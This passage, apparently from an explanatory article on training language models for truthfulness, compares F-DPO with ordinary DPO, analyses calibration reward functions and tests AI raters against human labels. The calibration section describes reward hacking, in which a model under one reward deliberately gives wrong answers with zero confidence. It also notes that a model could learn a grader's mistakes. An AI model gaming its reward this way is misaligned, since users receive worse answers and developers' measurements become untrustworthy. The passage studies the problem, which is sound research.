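F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models, although Gemma-2-2B still made more errors after F-DPO than before training. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less accurate, but this result may overstate the harm it does in practice. The researchers balanced the data across combinations of true and false answers before swapping the labels, which may have made false chosen answers more common than in ordinary preference data.

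Swapping labels usually helped less than adding the term. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced the hallucination rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the added term alone reduced it to 15.0%. Gemma-2-9B, however, did best with swapping alone.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both decided which answers were true and graded the results, so a model could raise its score by learning GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's grades and people's on a sample of answers. TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its correct answers don't depend on GPT-4o-mini. On its questions with one correct option, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.2% with ordinary DPO and rose to 58.5% with F-DPO.

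A model can give more accurate answers and still not be better calibrated. Huang and colleagues reduced confident errors by capping the gap between chosen and rejected answers, whereas F-DPO requires a larger gap. Testing the model's confidence would show whether the larger gap affects calibration when the chosen answers are true.

The method doesn't help when both answers are false, since it then trains the model towards whichever one the rater preferred. It also works poorly for fiction, where a user may want things that aren't true. The researchers recommend it for factual and safety-critical tasks rather than creative ones.

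### Rewarding honest confidence

An assistant that doesn't know the answer should at least say how unsure it is. Comparisons provide little incentive for this, since raters tend to mark hedges down. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, instead train models to give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, using questions with known answers. One family of rewards is

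reward if right = 1 − k(1 − c)²

reward if wrong = −k·c²

When k is 1, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores about 0.

With k at 2, the model still scores best on any given answer by reporting its confidence honestly. But the same honest answer now scores −0.12 on average, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it. This holds whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

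Tan and colleagues found this kind of reward hacking in a model with three billion parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about texts it was given, some of which were missing relevant passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k at 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy dropped almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so a bad reward doesn't always produce the bad behaviour.

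The researchers count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, but a user might prefer it to a guess with a 30% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that makes such abstentions worthwhile. The reward with k at 1 is the average of that rule over every level of penalty for a wrong answer, with more weight on the mild penalties. A deliberately false answer is harder to defend, even if the model states a confidence of 0, because a user may ignore the number.

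A reward that the model has no incentive to exploit can still work badly. One of the schemes that Tan and colleagues prove safe lowered accuracy on the easy questions in a mathematics set from 53% to 33%. All of these rewards also depend on someone knowing the right answer, so they can't calibrate a model on questions where the only evidence is what raters think.

### AI raters in place of people

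Boredom doesn't affect AI raters, and they have more factual knowledge than most lay raters. Developers often judge them by how well their labels match human labels, and they score well on this measure. On the 300 Chinese pairs that Jin and colleagues examined, GPT-4's labels matched those of the three students 84% of the time on average, while the students' labels matched one another's 78% of the time.

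An AI rater can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by always choosing the popular answer. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a friendly explanation of winter to a correct one. Two random raters then agree 61% of the time. An AI rater that always picks the friendly explanation agrees with a random rater 73% of the time, while one that always picks the correct explanation looks much worse because it agrees only 27% of the time.

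Very high agreement with human labels can even prove that an AI rater repeats human mistakes. Suppose each of 100 pairs has one true and one false answer, and people chose the false answer in 20 of them. An AI rater that matches 95 of their labels differs on only five, so it must repeat at least 15 of the 20 mistakes. A perfect AI rater would match only 80 labels, the same number as one that repeated all 20 mistakes and made 20 others.

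To find out whether an AI rater corrects human raters' mistakes or repeats them, a developer has to establish the right answers for a sample of pairs, including some on which every human rater agreed, and look separately at the pairs people got wrong. If the AI rater chooses the true answer in most of those pairs, it adds knowledge the human raters lacked. If it mostly chooses the false one, using it in place of people lowers the cost of labels without making them more accurate.

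Questions of taste need a different test, because the dissenting raters haven't made a mistake. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, an AI rater that always picks the short one matches the majority every time but never reflects the minority's preference. Researchers could run a fairer test on Community Alignment's prompts with ten or more raters by asking an AI rater to predict how the votes will split and comparing its prediction with the actual votes.
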